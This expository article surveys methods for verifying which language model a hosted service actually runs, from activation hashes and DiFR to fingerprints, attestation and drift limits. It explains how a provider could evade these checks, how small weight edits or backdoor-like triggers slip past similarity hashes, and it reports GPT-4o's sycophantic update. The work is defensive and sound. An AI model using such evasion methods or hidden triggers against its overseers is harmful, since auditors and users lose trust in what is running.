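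Jaghouar and colleagues added a separate check for text written by a smaller model. A large model usually gives high probabilities to the tokens it picks, but it gives many of a smaller model's tokens a probability near zero, and the validators look for this pattern. They also check that a solution ends either at the maximum length or with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1, so that contributors cannot save work by stopping early.

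### Checking the tokens with a shared random seed

Karvonen and colleagues offer a more direct way to check that the right model wrote the text. At temperatures above zero, language models choose tokens partly at random, so a dishonest provider can normally blame chance for an odd choice. Token-DiFR, the first of their two methods, prevents this by having the provider and the verifier use the same seed, a number that determines all the random choices.

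The method relies on a common way of choosing tokens. The software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same noise and can work out which token the reference model would have chosen. If ℓ is a token's score, g its noise and T the temperature, the divergence between the verifier's choice v and the provider's choice c is

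δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model is completing the sentence "You should":

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| rest | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| run | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The reference model would choose "sleep". δ is 0 if the provider returned "sleep", 0.1 if it returned "rest" and 3.2 if it returned "run". Rounding may explain a δ of 0.1 but is unlikely to explain 3.2. The verifier caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from runs it knows were done honestly.

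When the provider is honest, more than 98% of its tokens match the verifier's exactly. But when the provider has made a small change, such as using slightly lower precision, often more than 95% still match. A single answer may therefore contain little evidence, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens.

A verifier without the seed can still measure the probability that the reference model assigns to the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can defeat this simpler test by quantizing the model and then adjusting the temperature until the average probability matches the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

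### Sending compressed activations instead of the largest values

The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states, as TOPLOC does. The provider multiplies the hidden state a, a list of D numbers, by a random matrix P with only k rows, and sends the result. The verifier uses the same matrix on its own hidden state â and calculates the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that random projections approximately preserve the distances between long lists of numbers. SimHash uses random projections but keeps only their signs. Activation-DiFR keeps the projected values, so it detects smaller changes than SimHash does, as well as changes in a list's overall magnitude.

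Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, with up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered model looks more suspicious than one from an honest run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also report a stricter version that considers only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. These are the results for detecting 4-bit quantization in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the most rounding noise:

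| Method | Tokens per batch | AUC | AUC with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.9776 | 0.7915 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.9911 | 0.6658 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main claim is an AUC above 0.999 with 300 tokens for the first method and 2 for the second. The stricter column matters more to an auditor who checks many honest answers and cannot investigate hundreds of false alarms. By that measure, reliable detection takes somewhere between 300 and 1,000 tokens for the first method and between 2 and 4 for the second.

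Subtler changes take more tokens to detect. Providers can also save memory by reducing only the keys and values to 8 bits. To detect this in the same model, Token-DiFR needed about 10,000 tokens and Activation-DiFR about 16. Even with 10,000 tokens, Token-DiFR's standard average did not detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 unless the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

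TOPLOC's digests contain enough information to detect quantization too. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails for such small changes. But when they trained a classifier for each model on the same data, TOPLOC detected 4-bit quantization from only a few tokens. Activation-DiFR achieved the same accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. For Llama-3.1-8B, it needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect 8-bit keys and values with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.63.

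Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR does not detect text generated by a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such cheating would not pay, because the provider would still have to run the correct model to get valid activations. But they also note that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so a provider could save money this way. Jaghouar and colleagues evidently considered the risk real enough to add a check. Token-DiFR can detect this kind of cheating, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Activation-DiFR where the stakes are high.

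None of the altered configurations in their tests was a fine-tuned model. Quantization slightly shifts nearly all activations on every question, so the evidence builds up as the verifier checks more tokens. But a fine-tune that changes only the answers to questions about one drug leaves little evidence in an average over ordinary conversations.

### Deciding which differences count as honest

Both DiFR methods need a collection of honest runs to show how much variation is normal, and someone has to decide which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, results from Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used program, differed from the reference about as much as results from a version of the model with 8-bit keys and values. Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers runs out of their main analysis. If they had counted those runs as honest, the verifier would have had to tolerate the 8-bit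 version too.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared much more dissimilar hardware, an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. When both ran the same Qwen model, 30 of 1,024 hidden-state values had different exponents. The number rose to 170 when the NVIDIA machine ran a quantized copy. The two cases are clearly distinct, but the test covered only one model, and some of the researchers work for Gradient, a company with an interest in such networks.

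Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five public services that offered Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025. They used temperature zero, which requires no shared seed. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version that it advertised. Results from Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic diverged more. At Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the difference probably came from an older chat template with an older system prompt, so the weights may have been correct. A high score shows that a service differs from the reference, which doesn't necessarily make it worse.

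This kind of spot check works for accidental errors, but a dishonest provider could recognise requests at temperature zero and use the correct model only for those.

### What the verifier needs

All these methods require a verifier who holds the reference weights and can run them. They differ in their other requirements:

| Method | What the provider sends besides the text | What the verifier needs besides the weights | Detects text from a cheaper model? |
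|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash of activations | a digest | the same hardware and software, and the same batch shape or a mode that makes it irrelevant | no |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | thresholds that suit the model and hardware | no |
| Token-DiFR | nothing | the seed, the sampling software and a set of honest runs | yes |
| Activation-DiFR | a few numbers for some or all tokens | the random matrix and a set of honest runs | no |

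An open model meets the main requirement because anyone can download the weights and check their signature. If the clinic's provider keeps its weights secret, the clinic cannot use any of these methods itself. The provider can use them to find faults in its own service, or give the weights to an auditor both sides trust.

The verifier also needs the complete input, including any standing instructions the provider puts before the patient's question. If the provider keeps these secret, an answer may fail the check even if it came from the right model. And the verifier has to read the conversations it checks, which in a clinic include patients' medical questions.

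The clinic must also trust whoever does the checking. Wang and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for relying on a trusted verifier, and the validators in INTELLECT-2 were indeed trusted machines. In their own system, several randomly chosen participants repeat the computation and vote on the result, and a provider that loses the vote can ask for a second, larger group. The system doesn't rely on a single trusted verifier, but it assumes that most participants in the network are honest. Each participant that checks a part of the model still needs the reference weights for that part.

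## Hosted models that change under a fixed name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, again under the same name, which took about a day.

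OpenAI had made the update deliberately. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it later attributed the fault to relying too much on users' short-term feedback. The update had looked good in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while the others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

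If OpenAI had attached an exact hash of the weights to every answer, the hash would have changed with the rollout and, if OpenAI restored the same file, changed back with the rollback. Users could have told which version they had, and anyone who had tested the old version would have known when their results applied again. But the hash would have stayed the same on Sunday night, when the new system prompt changed the model's behaviour. It also would not have distinguished the bad update from the others, because OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new training that would have changed the hash.

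### What a model name refers to

The results of an audit are useful later only if people can tell which system the auditor tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call this requirement referential stability. They treat a model's name as an identifier i that leads each request to some configuration r(i; c). The configuration includes the weights, system prompt, safety filters, software and hardware, and c stands for the circumstances of the request, such as its time, its region or the user's account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if

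r(i; c) is the same for every c in C.

In the version-control system Git, a commit hash always refers to the same content because Git computes it from that content. A tag, which marks a release, stays fixed unless someone moves it, and a branch name moves to newer versions by design. A hosted model's name usually works like a branch name, but many audits rely on it as if it were a commit hash.

One name can also refer to different weights at the same time. During OpenAI's A/B test, rollout and rollback, two people using GPT-4o at the same moment could reach different weights. An auditor with one reference digest would have found a match or a mismatch depending on which server replied.

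Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a model "unbound" if nobody can recover the tested configuration from the model's name. The claim may still be true of the tested system, but a later user cannot tell whether it covers the current one. Their example is xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States stepped in. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

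The clinic's auditor could avoid this by approving the model's digest instead of its name. The approval would refer to one exact set of weights, but it would no longer apply after the next update.

### What OpenAI's system_fingerprint shows

OpenAI's API can return a short code called system_fingerprint with each answer. The API reference page *Create chat completion* says the code represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with". OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system has changed.

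Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in groups of 100, always from the same account, with the same prompt and seed and at temperature zero. Any variation therefore had to come from OpenAI's side:

| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
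|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names refer to snapshots, which OpenAI presents as fixed versions. Yet even for the most stable snapshot, an auditor who saved the most common value as a reference would have found a mismatch in 81% of the answers.

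These figures do not show that OpenAI changed the weights. The code reflects the serving configuration, and OpenAI does not publish how it computes the code. The open-source serving program vLLM returns a code with the same name. According to vLLM's *fingerprint*, the default code combines the software version, the way the operator has split the model across GPUs, and the first eight characters of a hash of the settings. If the operator installs a newer version of vLLM or uses four GPUs instead of two, the code changes even if the weights stay the same.

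Conversely, the code might stay the same if an operator replaces the weight file but keeps its name. The settings that vLLM hashes include the model's identity and quantization, but the documentation does not mention a digest of the weights. Operators can also replace the code with any text they like, or leave it out.

OpenAI's codes seem to carry some information about the model. The plain name gpt-4o and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 values, 94% of those seen for the snapshot. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says the plain name pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name. But a user who sees a new value cannot tell whether OpenAI has changed the model or only how it runs the model.

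Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code is not a stable reference, and their figures clearly support this. It is less certain that the dated names are unstable. They define a name as unstable only if it leads to configurations that differ materially, but they do not report whether the answers differed when the codes did. Some of the 223 configurations may differ only in how they round. OpenAI now marks the field that contains the code as deprecated, and its newer interface does not include it.

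### Why an exact hash is noisy when updates are frequent

The noise comes from the updates, not the hash function. An exact hash is practically certain to change whether the provider approved an update or an intruder made it, so a mismatch doesn't affect the odds that the change is tampering.

Suppose a provider makes 50 legitimate updates a year without announcing them, and someone tampers with the model once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. The share of mismatches that come from tampering is

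0.1 / (50 + 0.1) ≈ 0.2%.

Over ten years, the auditor sees 501 mismatches, only one of which was caused by tampering. Few auditors would keep investigating after the first hundred false alarms.

Now suppose the provider announces 49 of the 50 updates and signs the new digest each time. When the model's digest changes to an announced one, the auditor has an explanation. Each year leaves one update that the provider forgot to announce and 0.1 cases of tampering, so the share among the unexplained mismatches is

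0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%.

That makes 11 unexplained mismatches in ten years, few enough to investigate them all. The number is this low because the provider told the auditor which changes to expect, not because the hash improved.

The result depends on how often providers change their models, and the evidence is thin. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes among 189 hosted models over about four months. If the researchers monitored every model for the whole period, that is about 0.6 changes per model a year. They looked for changes in outputs, so they would have missed updates that had no visible effect but would still change an exact hash. With 0.6 legitimate updates a year and the same tampering rate as before, about 14% of mismatches would be tampering even if the provider announced nothing.

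*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates caused Grok to run with a modified system prompt. A hash of the weights would not have detected these changes.

The 9% figure also holds only if tampering never gets into an announced update, because the auditor would have no reason to investigate an update with a valid signature.

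### Why a similarity hash only moves the problem

An auditor might try to reduce the false alarms with a similarity hash that ignores small updates. With SimHash, each bit of the digest differs with probability θ/π when the weights turn by an angle θ. Suppose each update turns them by 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. With a 256-bit digest, the expected distance after one update is

256 × 0.02/π ≈ 1.6 bits.

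If the auditor allows up to 10 differing bits, a single update of this size almost never sets off an alarm. But the updates add up, and how quickly they do so depends on their directions. A model has so many weights that independent updates are almost at right angles to one another, so the total angle grows with the square root of their number. After 100 updates it is about √100 × 0.02 = 0.2 radians. If every update turns the weights the same way, the total is 100 × 0.02 = 2 radians. The expected distances from the original model are:

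| Number of updates | Independent directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 10 | 5 bits | 16 bits |
| 38 | 10 bits | 62 bits |
| 100 | 16 bits | 163 bits |

If the auditor always compares the model with the approved version, legitimate updates will eventually set off the alarm. At 50 updates a year, the expected distance passes 10 bits after about nine months if the updates move the weights in independent directions, and after about seven weeks if they all move them in the same direction. An ordinary update can set off the alarm if enough others came before it. An intruder who turned the weights by 0.02 radians in the first week, however, would probably have gone unnoticed.

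The auditor could instead compare each version with the one before it. The expected distance is then 1.6 bits per update, and the chance that an update exceeds 10 bits is about one in a million. The alarm may never go off, even if every update turns the weights in the same direction and the model has little in common with the approved one after 100 updates. An attacker with repeated access could exploit this by spreading a large change over many small steps.

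Making both comparisons catches the slow drift, but the auditor still has to choose a new reference whenever the distance from the old one exceeds the limit. Choosing the current model means approving it, and a count of differing bits can't justify that because it measures only the size of the change, not who made it or what it does.

### Update logs, incremental hashing and attestation

Several proposals would give the auditor more to go on than a bare digest. All of them need the provider's help, and none of them checks how an updated model behaves:

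| Remedy | What the provider has to do | Does it judge the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed update log | sign and publish the digest of every version before using it | no, it records who approved the version |
| Incremental hashing | keep a hash tree and recompute the parts that changed | no, it records where the weights changed |
| Attestation | run the model on hardware that signs a report of what it has loaded | no, it records what is running |
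| Signed lifecycle chain | sign a record at every stage from the training data to each answer | only the size of quantization errors |
| Drift-based identifier | register the model, measure its drift and register it again past a limit | only the size of the change |

A signed update log would work like Sigstore's public log. For each version, the provider would publish the date, the reason for the change, and digests of the weights and system prompt. In the GPT-4o case, the log would have listed new weights on 24 April, a new system prompt on 27 April and the old weights again from 28 April. Users who noticed the flattery could have traced it to a particular version. But that version's entry would have had a valid signature, so checking signatures would not have revealed the sycophancy.

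After the episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. These announcements help, but without a digest nobody can check whether the running model is the one OpenAI announced. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe it, requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", which may not include small updates.

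Frequent updates also increase the time spent on hashing. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that a model must be measured and signed again after every fine-tune or quantization. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, and a company may have to check dozens of variants a day. They propose hashing on the GPU, as Sentry does, and recomputing only the parts of the Merkle tree that an update affects. For a 16-gigabyte checkpoint with two million blocks, updating the tree after one block changes then takes 22 hashes instead of about four million.

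This saves a lot of work when an update changes a few layers or only adds a LoRA adapter, because the digest of the base model stays valid. It saves nothing when every layer changes. Spoczynski and Melara also claim that their method takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which seems optimistic. By their own figures, GPU memory bandwidth is around one terabyte per second, so just reading a gigabyte takes about a millisecond.

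Incremental hashing does not reduce the number of mismatches, because the root of the tree still changes with every update. Like any hash tree, it can show whether a change lies outside the layers the provider said it would update, but only if the provider also hashes the whole model from time to time. Rehashing only the parts that an update was supposed to change would miss tampering anywhere else.

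The clinic's auditor cannot tell from an update log or incremental hashing which model the provider is running. Attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot alter without detection. When the model starts, the hardware measures the weights and configuration, signs a report and ties a signing key to that report. The service signs each answer with that key, so the clinic can check that the answer came from a particular configuration without seeing the weights.

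Ristea and Mavroudis consider two solutions, attestation and identifying a model by its outputs, and regard attestation as the stronger. It would detect a provider that changes the model and tunes the new version to give the expected answers to an auditor's usual questions. It does not help if the provider controls the entire attestation system. It is also expensive, and they say the infrastructure for managing keys at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI. In Spoczynski and Melara's system, the fast hashing works on current hardware, but attestation has to wait for Intel's TDX Connect, which would extend the protected area from the processor to the GPU.

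Attestation can also produce more mismatches than a hash of the weights, because the attestation report also covers the software and settings and changes when any of them does. If reports changed as often as OpenAI's fingerprints, one model name could have dozens of valid reports within two months. The auditor would need a signed list of the approved configurations, which is another form of update log.

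### A signed chain from the training data to each answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) combines several of these methods. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual in March 2026 as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Such drafts are works in progress that expire after six months unless someone updates them, and this one was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

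In Sharif's scheme, the provider signs a record at each stage, and each record contains the hash of the one before it:

1. The training record contains the root of a Merkle tree of all the training documents.
2. The weights record contains a digest of the weights.
3. If the provider quantizes the model, a further record contains the digest of the result and the rounding error in each layer.
4. The deployment record ties a signing key to the weights and includes a hardware attestation.
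5. With each answer, the service sends a signature that covers the answer, the question, the time and the digest of the weights.

The clinic could check the signature on an answer and follow the chain back to the training data. This requires the hardware attestation, because without it whoever holds the key in the fourth record can sign text from any model.

The scheme would not have prevented the sycophantic update. OpenAI would have signed new records for it, and every check would have succeeded. The deployment record also has no field for the system prompt, so the change on Sunday night might have left no trace in the chain. Sharif explicitly leaves out checks of behaviour. The steps for checking an answer include an optional comparison of the weights' digest with "known-good model versions", but the clinic would have to find out for itself which versions are good.

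The scheme evaluates only one part of an update, quantization. Sharif recommends setting another threshold on the size of a change, in this case a maximum rounding error for each method, and rejecting models that exceed it, since unusually large errors in a layer may be a sign of tampering.

### Identifiers that allow some drift

Some proposals give AI systems official identifiers, like aircraft serial numbers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning them to instances, such as one user's chat session. An investigator could then trace an incident to a particular conversation and see, for example, which system prompt was in use. But a new identifier for every session would not show whether the model had changed between sessions.

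*AI Identification* (2026) attaches the identifier to the weights instead. The developer computes the SHA-256 digest of the weights, joins it to a company code and hashes the result again. A registration authority enters this identifier in a tamper-resistant registry. To avoid a new registration after every small update, the proposal adds a similarity measure called Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance (LZJD). The software breaks the registered file and the current one into sets of distinct byte strings, A and B, and calculates

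distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where the numerator counts the strings the two files share and the denominator counts all the distinct strings in either. If each file yields 1,000 strings and they share 900, the distance is 1 − 900/1,100 ≈ 0.18. Below a certain limit, the model keeps its identity. Above it, the developer has to register the model again or submit it to a review.

Each version is compared with the registered one, so slow drift will eventually exceed the limit. The proposal leaves the limit to regulators or companies and suggests no numbers. It also reports no experiments, so it is unknown how far a typical fine-tune would move the distance. *AI Identification* acknowledges that LZJD, like other bytewise measures, reacts strongly to harmless changes of file format or precision. LZJD also barely reacts to an edit of a few weights.

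The two halves of the proposal also conflict. A model that has drifted only slightly is supposed to keep its identity, but under the proposal's rules any change to the weights makes the proof of registration fail, because the SHA-256 digest no longer matches the registry. To avoid this, the registry would have to log every approved small update.

In the proposal, each registry entry has a separate field for the test result, and a model needs a "pass" there before anyone may use it in a regulated area such as medicine. A small distance does not count as evidence of safety. The drift limit determines when a model must be registered again, so an update that stays below the limit keeps the earlier version's "pass", however it changes the model's answers.

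## Why similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour

A drift limit makes sense only if models with similar weights behave similarly and models with very different weights behave differently. Neither is true in general, as two simple networks show.

### Very different weights, same function

The first network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂)

ReLU is a function that many networks apply in every layer. It leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The network has two hidden units, which each compute one intermediate number. The first unit reads x₁, and the network multiplies its result by 3. The second reads x₂, and the network multiplies its result by −2. Listing each unit's two incoming weights and then the two outgoing weights gives the vector

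(1, 0, 0, 1, 3, −2).

Now swap the two units, along with their connections. The vector becomes

(0, 1, 1, 0, −2, 3).

The network still adds the same two terms, just in the opposite order. For example, with inputs of 2 and 1, both versions give 4. This property is called permutation symmetry.

SimHash gives the two versions very different digests. The dot product of their weight vectors is −12 and each has a squared length of 15, so the cosine of the angle between them is −12/15 = −0.8, and the angle is about 143 degrees. Each bit of the digest therefore differs with probability 143/180, or about 80%, which gives an expected distance of 204 bits for a 256-bit digest. Two unrelated vectors would differ in about 128 bits, so the two versions are farther apart than unrelated networks would be, even though they compute the same function.

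A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders. *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning* (Glukhov, 2024) gives the example of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network. One of its layers has 120 units, which can be ordered in about 6.7 × 10¹⁹⁸ ways.

Ordinary updates rarely reorder units, so reordering will seldom cause a false alarm when an auditor compares successive versions of one model. But a thief may reorder units deliberately, and nothing makes two separate training runs put units with similar roles in the same places.

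Sorting the units into a standard order before hashing removes the problem. Lexicographic sorting compares the units' first incoming weights, then their second if the first are equal, and so on. If larger weights go first, the unit with incoming weights (1, 0) comes before the unit with (0, 1) in both versions of the network. Both vectors become (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, −2), so the SimHash distance between them is zero.

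Glukhov reports that sorting works well in practice but sometimes fails. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, explains one reason. Suppose two units have first weights of 0.500 and 0.499, and quantization changes the second to 0.501. Sorting then swaps the units along with all their weights, so a harmless rounding error can produce a large distance between the original and quantized models. Such near-ties are common in wide layers.

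Sorting also leaves other equivalences untouched. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many of them. Apart from rounding, none of these changes affects the output:

| Change to the weights | Where it applies | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 | ReLU units | ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z) |
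| Reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights | units that use the function tanh | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| Shift all the output scores by the same amount | softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | only the differences between scores matter |
| Double the query weights and halve the key weights | attention | attention uses only the product of queries and keys |

Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights in the example network by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives (10, 0, 0, 1, 0.3, −2). The expected SimHash distance from the original is 94 bits, and sorting doesn't reduce it. Kutomanov removes the effect of such rescaling by scaling every hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1 and adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, this changes the 10 back to 1 and the 0.3 back to 3.

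Some networks that compute the same function still have different weights after sorting and rescaling. For example, a ReLU unit whose input weights are all 0 outputs 0 whether its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs) is 0 or −1. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes another case, in which the input data never vary in some direction, so weights can change in that direction without affecting the output.

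This last equivalence holds only for the data seen so far. Suppose x₂ was zero in every test of the example network, and someone changes the first unit's weight for x₂ from 0 to 50. Every test result stays the same. But with inputs of 2 and 1, the network now gives 154 instead of 4. A backdoor trigger works in much the same way.

### Similar weights, different answers

The second network has a million weights, and its weight vector has a length of 20. It answers each patient's message with "emergency", "see a doctor this week" or "rest at home". Each answer has an output bias, a number that the network adds to the answer's score whatever the message says. Someone raises the bias for "rest at home" by 2.

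Softmax makes each answer's probability proportional to e^score, so the odds of "rest at home" rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 for every message. If the network used to give that answer a probability of 20% for a patient with chest pain, it now gives 65%.

The change barely affects the digest. If the bias was close to zero before, the edit moves the weight vector almost at a right angle to itself. It turns by an angle whose tangent is 2/20, which is about 0.1 radians or 5.7 degrees. The expected distance is

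256 × 0.1/π ≈ 8 bits.

An auditor who allows up to 10 differing bits would accept the edited network about 80% of the time. To avoid unstable sorting, Kutomanov proposes comparing which inputs activate each hidden unit, but this would not detect the edit because the output bias does not affect the hidden units. An exact hash would catch the edit every time, but it would also reject the harmless swap in the first network.

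Rounding the weights, known as quantization, can produce the same distance. The typical weight in this network has a size of 20/√1,000,000 = 0.02. If quantization moves each weight up or down by 0.002 at random, the total distance is again 2, and about 8 bits again differ. But these errors largely cancel out when the network adds up its weighted inputs, so the answers may hardly change.

A lower threshold doesn't solve this. To ensure that no edit to a single output bias raises an answer's odds by more than 10%, the auditor would have to reject any such edit larger than ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095. An edit of that size flips 0.4 bits on average, so the digest would usually stay the same. The digest is even less sensitive to such edits in larger networks. If the weight vector had a Euclidean length of 200, raising the bias by 2 would leave the digest unchanged 44% of the time.

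### The argument against relying on hashes

The two networks support a more general argument:

1. People who rely on a model care about how it behaves.
2. An exact hash shows whether the bytes are the same, and a similarity hash shows roughly how far the weights have moved.
3. A programmer can often read a changed line of ordinary code and predict its effect, but usually nobody can do this with a changed weight.

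A mismatch therefore does not show that a change is harmful, and a near match does not show that it is safe.

A SHA-256 mismatch doesn't show that a model has become harmful, and the same is true of ordinary software. But a programmer who has the source code can compare two versions of a program and read what changed. An auditor who compares two checkpoints gets a list of numbers, perhaps billions of them, which can't be read the way code can.

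People mostly care about a model's behaviour, but they also have other reasons to check it. The clinic would want to know that an intruder had replaced its model even if every answer so far had been harmless, because the intruder could do it again. For that purpose, the mismatch itself is important unless an approved update explains it.

The claim about what hashes show is also correct, but it understates the value of an exact match. Identical weights in the same architecture compute the same function, including on inputs nobody has tested. If the auditor tested the clinic's model last month and the digest still matches, the test results still apply, as long as the rest of the system hasn't changed. A near match doesn't guarantee this, because the difference may be in a weight that strongly affects the model's behaviour.

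The contrast with ordinary code is the weakest part of the argument, because code can be opaque too. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short Python function that returns "yes" if the SHA-256 digest of its input equals a stored value, and "no" otherwise. If someone changes the stored value, a programmer can see both possible outputs but has no practical way to find the input that now produces "yes".

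Some weights are easy to interpret. For example, raising an output bias makes the answer it belongs to more likely. The effect of changing a weight deep inside the network is much harder to predict because it depends on the input and on many other weights.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned language model, lets the model describe in words some of the ways fine-tuning has changed it.

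To get training data, the researchers made 4,760 small fine-tunes of the same model, each with a different hidden topic that appeared only when a message began with a secret three-digit code. One model, for instance, brought up American basketball if the code was right and answered normally otherwise. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

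Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 according to how close they came to the real topic. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its replies to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Asking it with the adapter added | 4.76 |

None of these methods used the trigger. The adapter did about as well as guessing from 20 questions that included the trigger, which an auditor would not normally have. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, although it was trained only on triggers that were codes.

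This is good evidence that a weight change can reveal behaviour that ordinary questions miss. If an intruder had fine-tuned the clinic's model to recommend a certain drug after a trigger phrase, a similar adapter might name the drug. However, the method needs access to the weights, so the clinic could use it on a hosted model only if the provider cooperated.

The adapters also worked only for the kind of change they had been trained on, and an auditor usually doesn't know in advance what kind to look for. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news that a model had learned from fine-tuning. It scored 4.22 on that task but only 1.22 on the hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news.

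The method also failed to find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 codes right on any of the five models tried. An attacker with a copy of the adapter might also be able to adjust a harmful fine-tune until its description sounded innocent. An alarming description is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but a harmless-sounding one is not enough to approve it.

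### Whether a model has an identity at all

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes from the gap between weights and behaviour that a model's identity is a convention and not a property of the model. The paper considers three ways of defining identity and finds a problem with each:

- **By behaviour.** Two models can agree on every tested input and differ on the next one. Tests can prove that two models are different, but no finite number of tests can prove that they are the same.
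- **By structure.** Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so the weights of two equivalent models need not match.
- **By training process.** Someone still has to decide when two training runs count as producing the same model.

Glukhov argues that anyone who says two models are the same should state the equivalence relation, the rule for what counts as the same. A quantized copy may be the same model under a rule that tolerates small differences in behaviour, but a different model under a rule about structure. A rule about structure requires what the paper calls a "gauge fix", a way of choosing one representative from all the equivalent sets of weights. Sorting and rescaling the units would be one example.

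An auditor only needs each set of weights, in a given architecture, to have one function, even if other weights have the same function. An auditor who insists on identical weights may therefore reject an equivalent model but will not accept one that computes something else. This makes Glukhov's claim that structure gives no reliable criterion of identity too strong for an integrity check. Requiring identical weights is also a convention, but a match guarantees the same function without further testing.

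A network's function sometimes determines its weights, apart from known symmetries. According to Zhao and colleagues, if two tanh networks compute the same function, then under certain conditions their weights differ only in the order and signs of the units. ReLU networks can have further equivalences, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggests that these become more likely in deeper networks and less likely as the input and the layers widen together.

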